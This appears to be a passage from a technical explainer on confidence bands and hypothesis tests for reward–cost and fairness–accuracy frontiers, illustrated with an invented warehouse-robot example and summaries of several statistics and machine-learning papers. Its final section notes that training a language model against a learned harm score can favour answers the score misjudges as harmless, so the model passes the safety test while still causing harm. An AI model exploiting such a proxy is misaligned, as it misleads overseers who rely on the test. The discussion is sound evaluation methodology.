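Bonferroni's correction loses almost nothing when the errors are independent, since the exact multiplier for ten independent normal estimates is 2.80. It is too cautious when the errors move together, as they do if the team tests all five policies on the same episodes. In that case, the team can estimate the multiplier with a bootstrap of the largest deviation:

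1. Draw 100 episodes at random from the 100 test episodes, with replacement. Keep the costs and rewards of all five policies together for each episode, so that the resample preserves their correlations.
2. Recompute the ten averages, and divide each one's distance from its original value by its standard error.
3. Record only the largest of the ten results.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and use the value that 95% of the recorded numbers don't exceed as the multiplier.

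Suppose any two policies' costs have a correlation of 0.8, as do their rewards, and costs and rewards are uncorrelated. The multiplier is then about 2.64 instead of 2.81, and the boxes shrink to ± 5.3 and ± 1.3. This reduction is only 6%, so the choice of method hardly matters for five policies. With 100 policies, the multiplier falls further, from 3.66 to about 3.17.

The bootstrap relies on the averages being roughly normal, so rare episodes with very high cost can make its bands inaccurate, just as they can a single interval. It also doesn't help with logged data when the effective sample size is tiny, as it was for policy E.

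### A band on a grid of budgets

The method above applies the bootstrap to averages, which are smooth functions of the data. The curve itself has kinks, and the ordinary bootstrap can fail near a kink. Recomputing the whole curve in each resample to see how much its height varies seems more direct, but it can therefore be unreliable near the kinks.

*Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2019) solved this problem for a different kind of frontier, one that shows how far a study's assumptions can fail before its conclusion no longer follows. One axis measures how far the assignment of a treatment departs from random. The other measures the share of people who may violate "rank invariance", the assumption that a person's rank in the distribution of outcomes is the same with and without the treatment. For each departure from randomness, the frontier gives the largest such share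 for which the conclusion still holds.

The formula for this frontier contains maxima and minima, as the formula for a reward–cost curve does, so it has kinks. Let $\hat\theta$ be the estimates that go into the frontier, $\phi$ the function that turns them into a frontier, $N$ the sample size and $\hat\theta^*$ the estimates from one bootstrap resample. Masten and Poirier approximate the error in the frontier, multiplied by $\sqrt N$, by the distribution of

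$$\frac{\phi\big(\hat\theta+\varepsilon\sqrt N(\hat\theta^*-\hat\theta)\big)-\phi(\hat\theta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Setting $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt N$ gives the ordinary bootstrap. The method instead uses a larger $\varepsilon$ that still shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, but more slowly than $1/\sqrt N$. It therefore exaggerates each resampled error, recomputes the frontier, and scales the change in the frontier back down. This helps because the estimates usually lie a little to one side of a kink by chance. The exaggerated errors are large compared with that distance, so the perturbed estimates fall on both sides of the kink in the right proportions.

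To build the band, they calculate these errors at a fixed grid of points and find the largest one in each resample. They then subtract a margin based on the 95th percentile of these maxima from the estimated frontier, which gives a lower limit that holds at all the grid points together. Because the frontier never rises, it is at least as high between two grid points as at the right-hand one, so they use the right-hand limit for the points in between. The resulting step function has the same coverage as the limits on the grid.

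A reward–cost curve never falls, so the steps go the other way. If the team calculates lower limits at budgets of 20 and 25, the limit at 20 also applies at 24. A finer grid makes the steps smaller but raises the multiplier, and Masten and Poirier warn that the approximation can fail if the grid is too dense around a kink. They suggest choosing $\varepsilon$ by simulating the coverage for several values and picking the one whose coverage is closest to 95%, but they call this a heuristic and postpone a formal analysis.

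They applied the method to wage data on 448 young men in northern Uganda, where a rebel group had abducted many of them to serve as soldiers. Sufficiently weak conclusions about the effect of abduction on wages held even when both assumptions failed at once. Some stronger conclusions were fairly robust to failures of rank invariance but not necessarily to departures from random assignment.

They constructed only a lower band because they wanted to know which combinations of assumptions safely support the conclusion. An operator who wants to know what reward a given budget guarantees likewise has reason to care mainly about the lower limit.

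This approach should suit a reward–cost curve with mixing, which has kinks but no jumps. Without mixing, the curve jumps wherever the budget reaches the cost of another policy. The bootstrap handles these jumps poorly, so the boxes are safer.

### Qini curves and the error in meeting the budget

Statisticians have worked out the errors in a budget curve most fully for one-off decisions about whom to treat. A Qini curve, which Radcliffe introduced in marketing in 2007, plots a treatment's total benefit against the amount spent on it when an organisation first treats the people it expects to respond best. It is a reward–cost curve for a fixed ranking of people, with cost measured in money rather than harm.

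Sverdrup, Wu and colleagues (2024) extend the Qini curve to a choice between several treatments in *Qini Curves for Multi-Armed Treatment Rules*. They first train a model to predict how much each person would gain from each treatment. On a separate test sample, they then assign treatments and upgrades to costlier ones, starting with those that add the most predicted benefit per unit of extra cost, until the budget runs out. In a simulated example with a budget of 0.2, the gain is 0.54 with one treatment alone, 0.60 with another alone, and 0.75 when different people get different treatments.

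The point in the ranking where the budget runs out varies between test samples, because each sample contains different people. A standard error that treated this cutoff as fixed would be wrong. Sverdrup and colleagues prove that the estimated gain at a given budget is still approximately normal in large samples, and that resampling gives valid intervals. Their bootstrap repeatedly reruns the whole allocation on random halves of the sample.

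They treat the cost of each treatment as known. In *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs*, Kalashnov, Munro and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption for a single treatment. In one example, a hospital has 100 intensive care beds. Some patients gain 10 percentage points in their chance of survival but stay for 20 days, while others gain 5 points and stay for 5 days. Filling the beds with long-stay patients saves 0.5 lives a day, while filling them with short-stay patients saves one. The hospital therefore has to estimate both the benefit and the cost in bed-days to rank patients.

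Their result also shows how the two errors combine. Let $V$ be the expected benefit of treating everyone above the cutoff and $G$ the expected cost. Let $V_i$ and $G_i$ be the contributions of person $i$ to the estimates of each, and let $V'$ and $G'$ be the rates at which $V$ and $G$ change as the cutoff moves. In large samples, the error in the height of the curve at a fixed budget is the average over people of

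$$\psi_i=(V_i-V)-\frac{V'}{G'}\,(G_i-G).$$

The ratio $V'/G'$ is the slope of the curve, also called the shadow price. If the sample by chance makes treatment look 1 unit too expensive, the budget seems to run out early, and the estimated benefit is too low by 1 unit times the shadow price.

The same reasoning applies to the robot if the operator mixes D and E to use a budget of exactly 25. The slope there is 0.2, the estimated reward is 19.2, and the standard error is 0.53 if the errors are independent. The pointwise 95% interval is 19.2 ± 1.0, while the boxes with mixing give a band from 15.8 to 21.4. The band is wider partly because it uses a larger multiplier. It also allows the worst errors in cost and reward to occur together, whereas the formula accounts for independent errors partly cancelling. However, the formula assumes that the curve is smooth at the budget, which is doubtful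 here because the curve has a kink at D, and D's estimated cost is only half a standard error below 25.

Both papers give intervals for one budget at a time. In simulations by Sverdrup and colleagues, the 95% intervals contained the true gain in 93% to 96% of tests at each of ten budgets. The chance that all ten intervals contain their true gains at once could be much lower. If the estimates are normally distributed, it would be at least 60%. It would be closer to 95% if the errors at different budgets were strongly correlated, which seems likely because the same people appear at every budget.

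Kalashnov and colleagues' analysis of Oregon's Medicaid lottery shows how this can affect a conclusion. In 2008, the state used the lottery to fill a limited number of places in the health insurance programme. The analysis uses the lottery data to estimate how much better the state could do by choosing people for their expected health benefit per unit of care. The outcome is the percentage of people who report good health, and the estimates below show how much a targeting rule based on random forests improves it compared with random allocation on the same budget. The wider intervals show what Bonferroni's correction would give if someone had looked at five budgets before choosing this one.

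| Budget per person | Gain over random choice, in percentage points | Standard error | 95% interval, one budget | 95% interval, five budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prescribed medication | 1.30 | 0.50 | 0.3 to 2.3 | 0.01 to 2.6 |
| One outpatient visit | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.04 to 1.7 | −0.2 to 1.9 |

For outpatient visits, the evidence that targeting helps disappears once the interval allows for a search over five budgets. Kalashnov and colleagues note that a policymaker who uses the curve to choose a budget would prefer inference for the whole curve, but they leave this to future work. A workable substitute would be to choose a few budgets in advance and bootstrap the largest deviation across them. Since an organisation can always spend less than its budget, a lower limit at one budget also applies to the best result it could achieve with any larger budget.

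### Why the true curve has a lower limit but no upper limit

The bands so far cover only policies or rankings that someone already has, but the true curve also includes policies that nobody has found. The lower limit also holds for the true curve, because if C earns at least 15.6 within the budget, the best available policy can't earn less. The upper limit of 21.4 doesn't, because it applies only to the best of these five.

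The example with crowded and quiet floors shows how easily an untested policy can beat the tested ones. There, C had a cost of 14 on quiet floors and 39 on crowded ones, while D had a cost of 24 on both. If 20% of floors are crowded and rewards don't depend on the floor, a robot that runs C on quiet floors and D on crowded ones has a cost of 16 and a reward of 17.4. C alone has a cost of 19 and a reward of 17, and the best random mixture of the original five has a reward of only 15.2 at a cost of 16. More tests of A to E would narrow their boxes but would not reveal this sixth policy.

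Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, state this asymmetry precisely for another tradeoff. They study the smallest possible unfairness of a classifier at each level of accuracy, where unfairness might be the gap between two groups' selection rates. They train one network that takes the penalty on unfairness as an extra input, using many random penalties during training, and then trace out the curve by changing that input. A conventional approach trains dozens of networks, each with a different penalty. Their single network took about 105 minutes to train, compared with about 100 minutes for each of 40 separate networks.

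They then use data held back from training to put intervals around the network's accuracy and unfairness at a given penalty. Suppose its accuracy is at least $a^-$ and its unfairness at most $u^+$, each with a probability of 97.5%. Then, with a probability of at least 95%, the smallest achievable unfairness at accuracy $a^-$ is no higher than $u^+$, because this network achieves both limits. The result holds however well the network was trained, although bad training makes the limit less useful. The logic is the same as for a single box in the robot example, except that the guarantee is an upper limit, because lower unfairness is better.

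The limit on the other side contains an unknown quantity. If $a^+$ is the upper limit on accuracy, $u^-$ the lower limit on unfairness and $\tau^*$ the true curve, then with a probability of at least 95%,

$$\tau^*(a^+)\;\ge\;u^--\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the trained network's unfairness and the lowest unfairness that any network of its kind could achieve at the same accuracy. We can't determine this gap from test data because it depends on networks that nobody has trained.

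Taufiq and colleagues handle this with a sensitivity analysis. They train a few extra networks separately, usually two, and check whether any beats the main one. If so, they set $\Delta$ to the largest gap and shift the whole limit by that amount. If the robot team trained two more policies and one had an estimated cost of 20 and an estimated reward of 18.5, the gap would be 1.1, because the line between C and D gives 17.4 at that cost. The upper limit at a budget of 25 would then rise from 21.4 to 22.5.

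In their experiments, the extra networks shifted the limit for only 2 of 12 curves. The researchers also compared the intervals with results from seven other training methods, shown here as the share of each method's measured tradeoffs that fell outside the intervals.

| Training method | Better than the intervals allow | Worse than the intervals allow |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 3% | 45% |
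| Post-processing (RTO) | 0% | 35% |
| Penalty, "logsig" version | 0% | 33% |
| Reductions | 0% | 21% |
| Penalty, linear version | 1% | 14% |
| Kernel density method | 0% | 3% |
| Separately trained networks | 0% | 2% |

The right-hand column identifies training methods that can probably be improved on. The middle column shows only that methods available at the time rarely beat the limit, and a new method could still do so. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* also proves that the gap shrinks as training data grow, provided the network minimises unfairness on the training data subject to the accuracy constraint. Ordinary training of a large network may not find that minimum.

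The guarantee also applies to only one accuracy level, which depends on the held-out data, so it is not a simultaneous band. To cover 20 settings of the penalty together, a team using Hoeffding's inequality would need margins about 35% wider, which is a modest increase for being able to scan the curve.

### Assumptions that provide an upper limit

An upper limit on the true curve has to come from knowledge about all policies, not only the tested ones. Some limits are obvious. For example, if the warehouse never has more than 30 packages to deliver in an episode, no robot can deliver more than 30. These limits are valid but usually too high to help choose a budget.

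The Lagrangian offers a tighter one. For any price $\lambda\ge 0$ and any policy that meets the budget $d$, adding $\lambda(d-J_C(\pi))$ to its reward can't lower the total, so

$$R^*(d)\;\le\;\lambda d+\max_{\pi}\big[J_R(\pi)-\lambda J_C(\pi)\big].$$

With a penalty of 0.3, policy D has the highest net reward of the five, 19 − 0.3 × 24 = 11.8. If the engineers could prove that no policy has a net reward above 12.5, the true curve at a budget of 25 could not exceed 12.5 + 0.3 × 25 = 20. In a small grid world with known transition probabilities, they could calculate the maximum net reward exactly. With a neural network in a real warehouse, they know only the net reward of the best policy that training found. The maximum could be higher by an unknown amount, so that figure can't give them an upper limit on the curve.

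A simple enough statistical model can limit the gap. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025, revised October 2026), Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney assume that outcomes in two groups follow linear models with different coefficients, and that one linear predictor has to serve both groups. This could describe a lender that is not allowed to use separate models for different groups. Each point on their frontier minimises a weighted average of the two groups' prediction errors, and changing the weight traces out the frontier.

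One bound limits the distance between the true errors of a predictor fitted to limited data and the errors at the frontier point it was meant to reach. With high probability, the bound holds for every weight at once, so one can compare points along the frontier without a further correction. It scales with the inverse square roots of the two sample sizes.

This result bounds how far the fitted predictors can fall short of the true frontier, a quantity that Taufiq and colleagues had to guess. It does not give a confidence band around measured points, and it requires much stronger assumptions. A linear regression with squared errors has a single best solution that a computer can find, so all the shortfall comes from limited data. A trained robot policy may also fall short because training stopped improving before it reached the best policy, and bounds of this kind do not cover that shortfall.

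Fallah and colleagues also found that limited data can move a predictor along the frontier as well as away from it. The overall loss may rise only slightly while one group's error goes up and the other's goes down. In the robot example, a team might aim for D but end up closer to E, with a reward that looks fine but a higher cost than intended.

Their advice on data collection follows from the same analysis. When the groups' coefficients are similar, a planner should collect more observations from the group with more weight in the objective and more variable characteristics. When the coefficients are very different and the planner doesn't know how those characteristics are distributed, a more even split is better, even if the planner cares mostly about one group.

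### Curves with missing outcomes

A band can also fail because the test recorded outcomes for only some cases. For example, a lender sees whether people repay only if it gave them a loan. Liu and colleagues (2026), cited by Fallah and colleagues, propose a framework for large-sample inference over the fairness–accuracy frontier when outcomes are selectively observed.

Ordinary bands do not account for missing scores, as the robot example shows. Suppose a reviewer scored only 90 of C's 100 episodes, with an average cost of 19. If nothing is known about the other ten, their average could be anywhere from 0 to 100, so C's average over all 100 episodes could be anywhere from 17.1 to 27.1. Scoring 90% of 10,000 episodes would leave this range just as wide, and a band would have to add its statistical margins on top. To narrow the range, the team needs to know something about why the scores are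 missing. If the reviewer skipped episodes at random, an ordinary band is enough. If the reviewer ran out of time on the complicated ones, the true cost is probably above 19.

### From single decisions to sequences of actions

The box method carries over to sequential decisions unchanged. It uses only the total cost and reward of each episode, so the actions within an episode can affect each other in any way, as long as the episodes are independent. The lower limit on what is achievable carries over for the same reason. The grid method also carries over if the team resamples whole episodes and the estimates are roughly normal.

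The results for Qini curves don't carry over to the individual actions of a robot. They depend on ranking people by the ratio of benefit to cost, which works because treating one person doesn't change the costs and benefits of treating the next. When a robot speeds up, it changes the situation it faces a second later, so its actions have no fixed ratio of benefit to cost.

*Qini Curve Estimation under Clustered Network Interference* (Karlsson, van den Akker and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when this independence fails in a simpler setting. In its simulated marketplace, promoting one seller takes sales away from others in the same cluster, and this systematically biased standard Qini curves. An unbiased estimate can be obtained by using only the clusters in which a randomised experiment happened to treat exactly the sellers that the policy would treat, and weighting them up. But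 the variance of this estimate grows exponentially with cluster size. If the experiment treats each seller with probability one half, the variance formula includes a factor of $2^M-1$ for a cluster of $M$ sellers, or 1,023 for ten sellers.

Importance sampling has the same problem in long episodes, where time steps take the place of sellers. One remedy Karlsson and colleagues propose is to assume that a seller's outcome depends only on its own treatment and the share of the cluster treated. For ten sellers, this reduces 1,024 possible combinations to 22. It makes the estimate much less variable, but biased if outcomes also depend on which other sellers are treated. A similar assumption for a robot would be that harm depends only on how often it drove fast, regardless of whether people were nearby.

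The Qini results do apply to one sequential problem. Suppose the operator can see how crowded the floor is before each episode and then picks one of the five policies for the whole episode. Each episode then corresponds to a person and each policy to a treatment, and whatever happens during the episode is part of the outcome. If the operator assigns policies to test episodes at random, the team can estimate the value of matching the policy to how crowded the floor is at any budget, with valid pointwise intervals.

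Existing theory doesn't fully cover the robot team's case, because the team has five policies to choose from and has to estimate their costs. Sverdrup and colleagues allow several treatments but take costs as known. Kalashnov and colleagues estimate costs but allow only one treatment, and they say that combining several treatments with estimated costs needs further work. Until then, the team could fix a handful of matching rules in advance, such as using C on quiet floors and D on crowded ones, test each rule as a separate policy, and give each its own box.

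## Certifying which policies meet a cost limit

An operator who only has to approve or reject particular policies needs a list of those whose true costs are almost certainly below the limit, not a band around the whole curve. Making this list requires only an upper bound on each policy's cost, so the margins can be narrower than those of a band, which must also cover rewards.

### Testing one policy against the limit

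The test starts by assuming that the policy is unsafe. For a policy $\pi$ and a limit $d$, the null hypothesis is

$$H_\pi:\;J_C(\pi)>d.$$

The team certifies the policy only if its test results would be very unlikely under this hypothesis. The *p-value* measures this as the probability that a policy with a true cost exactly at the limit would get an average as low as the one the team observed. If the averages are roughly normal, the p-value is below 5% exactly when the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on cost is below $d$.

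| Policy (invented) | Estimated cost | p-value for a limit of 25 | 95% upper limit, one policy | 95% upper limits, all five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | below 0.0001% | 12.3 | 13.7 |
| B | 14 | below 0.0001% | 17.3 | 18.7 |
| C | 19 | 0.13% | 22.3 | 23.7 |
| D | 24 | 31% | 27.3 | 28.7 |
| E | 29 | 98% | 32.3 | 33.7 |

C passes and D fails. D's failure doesn't show that it is over the limit, only that the team can't rule this out.

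The guarantee is that a policy whose true cost exceeds the limit passes at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a certified policy has a 95% chance of being safe. Suppose 100 teams each test one policy, and 90 of the policies have true costs barely above the limit of 25 while the other ten have a true cost of 24. On average, about 4.5 of the 90 and 1.3 of the ten will pass, so most of the certified policies will be over the limit. They will be only slightly over it, and a policy with a true cost of 27 would pass only 0.4% of the time.

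Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. A team that repeatedly tests a policy with a cost barely above the limit, using fresh episodes each time, has a 23% chance of getting it to pass within five attempts.

### Testing several policies

When the team tests all five policies, it usually wants a 95% chance that the whole list is correct. The Bonferroni correction achieves this by limiting the chance of error to 1% for each policy, which raises the margin from 3.3 to 4.7. The last column of the table uses this larger margin. Policy C still passes, at 23.7.

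*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids the correction. The team chooses an order before seeing the test data, normally from the policy it expects to be safest to the riskiest. It then tests each policy at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. In the example, A, B and C pass, D fails, and the team does not test E.

This needs no correction because any mistake must start with the first policy in the order whose true cost is over the limit. The team certifies that policy at most 5% of the time. It can wrongly certify later policies only in those same cases, so later mistakes don't raise the overall chance of certifying an unsafe policy.

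If C's true cost is 19, the narrower margin raises its chance of passing from about 75% with Bonferroni to about 91% with fixed-sequence testing.

However, fixed-sequence testing can exclude a good policy if the order is wrong. In the earlier example with busier warehouses, C's true cost rose to 26.5 while D's stayed at 24. Suppose the team tested there with 2,500 episodes per policy and got estimates equal to the true costs. Testing would stop at C, before reaching D. With Bonferroni, the team would certify D, with an upper limit of 24.9. Fixed-sequence testing is therefore a good choice only when the team is confident that the order is right and won't change between training and deployment.

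### Learn then Test and Pareto Testing

A single trained model often has adjustable settings, such as a threshold for refusing requests. Each combination of settings is effectively a different policy, and there may be thousands of them. The Learn then Test framework (Angelopoulos et al., 2021) treats choosing among them as a hypothesis-testing problem. After training the model, a team lists the settings to consider, computes a p-value for each from separate calibration data, and applies a multiple-testing correction such as Bonferroni or fixed-sequence testing.

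The framework also handles several limits at once, such as one on collisions and one on near misses. The team uses the largest of the p-values for the separate limits. Combining the limits this way requires no further correction, because a policy that breaks one limit can pass only if its p-value for that limit is misleadingly small.

With thousands of settings, Bonferroni becomes very strict and a sensible order is hard to guess. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, use part of the data to find the order:

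1. Split the calibration data into two parts.
2. On the first part, estimate every objective and keep only the undominated settings, which form an estimated frontier.
3. Order these settings by their p-values on the first part, from safest to riskiest.
4. On the second part, compute new p-values and test along the frontier until the first failure.
5. Among the settings that passed, choose the one that does best on the objective without a limit. If none passed, don't deploy any.

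Lucky results in the first part can produce a bad order, but they can't make an unsafe setting pass, because the second part is independent.

Splitting the data widens the margin in the final test because fewer episodes are left for it. If the robot team used 50 of its 100 episodes for each step, that margin would be 4.7, the same as with Bonferroni, so Pareto Testing would gain nothing for five policies. But with 6,480 settings and a permitted error of 10%, Bonferroni requires a margin of 4.17 standard errors, while a test on half the data requires the equivalent of 1.81.

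Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues used that number of settings in their experiments. They took BERT, a language model with 12 layers, and reduced its computation by dropping words from the input, stopping after fewer layers, and removing some of its attention heads (parallel components within each layer). They limited the loss of accuracy to values between 2.5 and 20 percentage points and minimised computation within each limit. They repeated this on five text classification tasks, with 50 to 100 random splits of the data.

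On a question-answering task, choosing the setting with the least computation among those that appeared to meet the accuracy limit broke the limit more often than the permitted 10%. So did testing every setting at the 10% level without a correction. All the methods with a correction stayed within 10%, and Pareto Testing needed the least computation among them on every task and at every limit. One competing method used the same split but ordered all the settings by p-value alone. It was about as safe but chose settings that needed more computation, because it ignored differences in computation between settings with similar accuracy.

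The accuracy limit here stands in for a cost limit, and the examples were independent pieces of text. The method would apply in the same way to robot episodes, but the experiments don't show how well it works for rare, severe costs.

### A calibrated frontier

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues note that repeating the procedure for different limits gives a calibrated frontier, which consists of the best certified choice at each limit. Here is the frontier for the robot.

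| Limit (invented example) | Certified policies | Estimated reward of the best certified policy | Best estimated reward without certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A | 10 | 14 |
| 20 | A, B | 14 | 17 |
| 25 | A, B, C | 17 | 19 |
| 30 | A to D | 19 | 20 |
| 35 | A to E | 20 | 20 |

The calibrated frontier is one policy behind the estimated curve until the cost limit reaches 35. The guarantee covers only the costs, and the rewards are ordinary estimates, which is why the simultaneous band gave a lower figure of 15.6 at a budget of 25.

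Each run of fixed-sequence testing has a 5% chance of error at one cost limit chosen in advance. An operator who looks at the whole table before choosing a cost limit faces a higher chance of error, up to roughly 23% for these five policies. The Bonferroni limits avoid this because they hold at every budget simultaneously, like the boxes behind the simultaneous band. They also certify the same policies at all five cost limits in the table, so here the operator can have the stronger guarantee without losing any certified policies.

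Most of a frontier is of little use when choosing a policy for one limit, because the cautious end performs poorly and the risky end has no chance of passing. *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) therefore searches only near the highest measured loss that would pass. Under Hoeffding's inequality, this threshold is 3.5% for a limit of 5%, a permitted error probability of 10% and 5,000 cases. The search needed only 50 evaluations to match a grid of more than 6,000 settings, which matters most when each evaluation requires training another model.

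### Estimating the risk of a given setting

*Inverse conformal risk control* starts from a policy and estimates an upper value for its risk, whereas certification starts from a limit and looks for policies that meet it. Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, apply it to robust optimisation, where a planner prepares for the worst outcome within some range. A wide range usually includes the actual outcome but leads to expensive decisions. Their frontier shows the tradeoff between the probability that the outcome falls outside the range and the regret, which is the extra cost compared with a decision made knowing the outcome in advance.

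If losses lie between 0 and $B$ and average $\bar\ell$ over $n$ cases, their simpler estimate is

$$\tilde\alpha=\frac{n}{n+1}\,\bar\ell+\frac{B}{n+1}.$$

This is the average after adding one imaginary case with the worst possible loss. Computing both risks for every range and removing the dominated points gives what Zhou and Zhu call a certified frontier.

"Certified" has a weaker meaning here than in Learn then Test. The estimate is at least as high as the true risk on average over repeated samples, but any single estimate can be too low. In the robot example, the formula gives 24.8 for D, just under the limit of 25. If D's true cost were 26, the formula would still give a figure under 25 in about 19% of tests. Zhou and Zhu also provide a margin that turns the estimate into a high-probability bound. For 100 episodes and a 5% chance of error, the margin is 15.4, which puts even A over the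 limit, at 25.3.

The guarantee also requires the planner to fix the range before seeing the frontier. For planners who want to see the frontier first, Zhou and Zhu split the data, using one half to draw the frontier and the other to compute new estimates for the chosen range. This is the same remedy as a fresh test for a selected policy.

The experiments covered four standard problems, including stock ordering and investment portfolios, with up to 50 calibration cases. Plain averages often underestimated the true risks, while the corrected estimates reliably covered them. However, each estimate was averaged over 100 repetitions before it was checked, so the experiments test whether the guarantee holds on average, not whether a single estimated frontier is reliable. On a shortest-path problem with 30 candidate ranges, the average distance between the estimated and true frontiers fell from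 0.11 with ten cases to 0.04 with 30. The method seems useful for choosing a sensible region of the curve with little effort, but a team would still need a high-probability test before deployment.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

Splitting the data is wasteful when effects are small compared with the noise. A policy that looks good in one half may fail in the other, even if it is safe. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses all the data for both steps by making the choice less sensitive to individual observations.

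A selection method is $\epsilon$-stable if changing one observation barely changes the probability of any result. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one observation, and any set of results $S$,

$$P\big(\mathcal A(D)\in S\big)\;\le\;e^{\epsilon}\,P\big(\mathcal A(D')\in S\big).$$

Chance variation in the data has little effect on what a stable method selects, so a small correction is enough to account for it. *SNPL* achieves stability by adding random noise. It computes a confidence limit for each candidate, adds noise to the limit and the passing threshold, and keeps up to ten candidates that pass. It then recomputes their limits at a slightly stricter level, checks them without noise, and picks the best performer that passes. If none passes, it keeps the existing policy.

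With the paper's settings, the stricter level is about 8% instead of 10%, and it is divided among at most ten policies. In the main experiment, Bonferroni would have to divide the 10% among all 2,949 candidates.

That experiment used about 13,000 observations from a randomised trial of text messages at a technology company. A new policy had to keep more users than the existing one without raising delivery costs by more than 50%. Cho and colleagues drew samples of different sizes from the data and repeated the selection 300 times. At 12,000 observations, with bounds that hold for any sample size, *SNPL* returned a new policy in 99.3% of runs. Data splitting and Bonferroni did so in at most 34%. None of these methods returned an unsafe policy at that sample size.

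The advantage depends on how noisy the data are. With bounds that assume approximate normality, Bonferroni gave larger average gains than *SNPL* at 4,000 observations, because it could choose from all the candidates instead of a random few. The experiment treated estimates from the full dataset as the true values, so its error rates depend on the accuracy of those estimates.

The method would probably not be worth the trouble for the robot team. The team has only five policies, and because of the noise, repeating the analysis on the same data could give a different answer, which a regulator might find hard to accept. The theory also covers only one-off decisions.

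### Improving on the policy already in use

Sometimes nobody has set a cost limit, but the current policy is considered acceptable. For this case, *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) requires that, with high probability, a new policy does at least as well as the current one on every objective, within a small tolerance.

This can be much stricter than a budget. If the robot team currently uses B, a new policy must have a cost of at most 14 and a reward at least as high as B's. C would fail even though it meets the budget of 25. If B is already on the true curve, no policy can be a clear improvement, so the approach is most useful when the current policy is well below the curve. Satija and colleagues explain that their method can also work with fixed limits, and returns no solution when it can't guarantee them.

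S-OPT and H-OPT both learn a new policy from logged data. S-OPT fits a model to the log and lets the policy depart from current behaviour only where the log contains enough data. H-OPT proposes a policy using one part of the log and checks it with off-policy bounds computed from the other part, dividing the permitted error between the objectives.

They tested both on 100 random grid worlds in which an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding pits. The logs contained 10 to 2,000 episodes. Maximising a weighted sum of the objectives often made at least one of them worse, however long the log was. S-OPT and H-OPT kept the failure rate below the permitted 10%, though S-OPT failed more often when they let it depart further from current behaviour. With well-chosen settings, S-OPT produced larger improvements than H-OPT from the same amount of data.

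They also used hospital records from 20,954 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The two objectives were survival and avoiding treatments that doctors had rarely given in similar situations. The figures are doubly robust estimates, since nobody tried the policies on patients.

| Policy | Estimated survival score (higher is better) | Estimated penalty for rare treatments (lower is better) |
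|---|---|---|
| Doctors' current practice | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Maximise survival, no constraints | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| S-OPT, all weight on survival | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| S-OPT, equal weights | 86.8 | 2.5 |

The unconstrained policy has the highest survival score but doubles the penalty for rare treatments. It also recommends drugs that raise blood pressure in 78% of the situations in which doctors usually gave none, which makes its high score hard to trust. Both S-OPT policies meet the constraints according to the estimates, but the one with equal weights is better on both objectives. A policy can therefore pass a safety test and still be far from the frontier. Satija and colleagues warn that the results don't show that any of these policies is ready for use in hospitals.

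### High-confidence training from human feedback

Chittepu and colleagues build a safety test into the training of language models. They train one model on human comparisons to score how helpful an answer is, and a cost model to score how harmful it is. They then set some prompts aside and train the language model on the rest, requiring the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay below the cost limit. This requirement is stricter than the final test, so that the trained model is more likely to pass. The final test uses the prompts set aside to compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If this bound exceeds the cost limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found", and the team can keep its original model.

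In 30 trials with a small model and a permitted error of 10%, the procedure never returned an unsafe model. By the same calculation as for zero collisions, the true failure rate could be as high as 9.5%, just within the permitted error. Every candidate passed the final test, so the experiment suggests the strict training worked but doesn't show how well the test would catch an unsafe model.

A second experiment used 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the safety test, and tried each method at five cost limits. The models from the new procedure met all five, but Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the confidence margin, failed to meet the two strictest. Each method had only one trial per limit, so these results are fairly weak evidence about how often either one fails.

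### Rejecting policies that are safe

Critics often object that these tests reject too many good policies. If D's true cost is 24, it meets the budget but passes only 13% of the time with 100 episodes. Tests based on bounds that hold for any distribution are even harder to pass. With a limit of 5% and a permitted error of 10%, a policy with no harmful cases still needs at least 461 cases to pass under the Hoeffding bound. It needs only 45 under an exact binomial calculation, which is available when each case is either harmful or harmless.

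When a policy fails the test, keeping the current policy or collecting more data is reasonable if the current policy is acceptable, but not if it causes more harm than the rejected one. For example, a human driver might cause more accidents than an automated system that narrowly fails its test.

The team would do better to train policies that are easier to certify. The robot's passing threshold is a measured cost of 21.7, so a policy with that true cost passes half the time, while one with a true cost of 19 passes about 91% of the time. Chittepu and colleagues apply this idea by setting a stricter limit in training than in the final test. This gives up some reward, but less than training to the full limit and then having to fall back on a much more cautious policy. Using exact tests where possible and shortening the list of candidates before the final test also help, and neither reduces reward.

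### A learned cost is not the same as harm

The test by Chittepu and colleagues doesn't account for errors in the cost model, so a language model can pass it with high confidence and still cause harm. Training makes this more likely because it favours answers that the cost model scores as harmless, including those scored wrongly.

The cost limit may also be hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons of which answer is more harmful. The scores would fit those comparisons equally well if the same number were added to all of them, so a score of zero doesn't by itself mark the boundary between harmful and harmless answers. Safe RLHF added training terms to push the scores of harmful and harmless answers apart, but Chittepu and colleagues' newer method omits them.

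Chittepu and colleagues partly address the concern by using GPT-4, a separate language model, to compare the new model's answers with Safe RLHF's on 100 prompts. GPT-4 rated the new model's answer less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29, with 25 ties. This is borderline evidence of an improvement, and comparing two models can't show that either meets an absolute limit. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test, and acknowledge that changes in that mix can weaken the guarantee.

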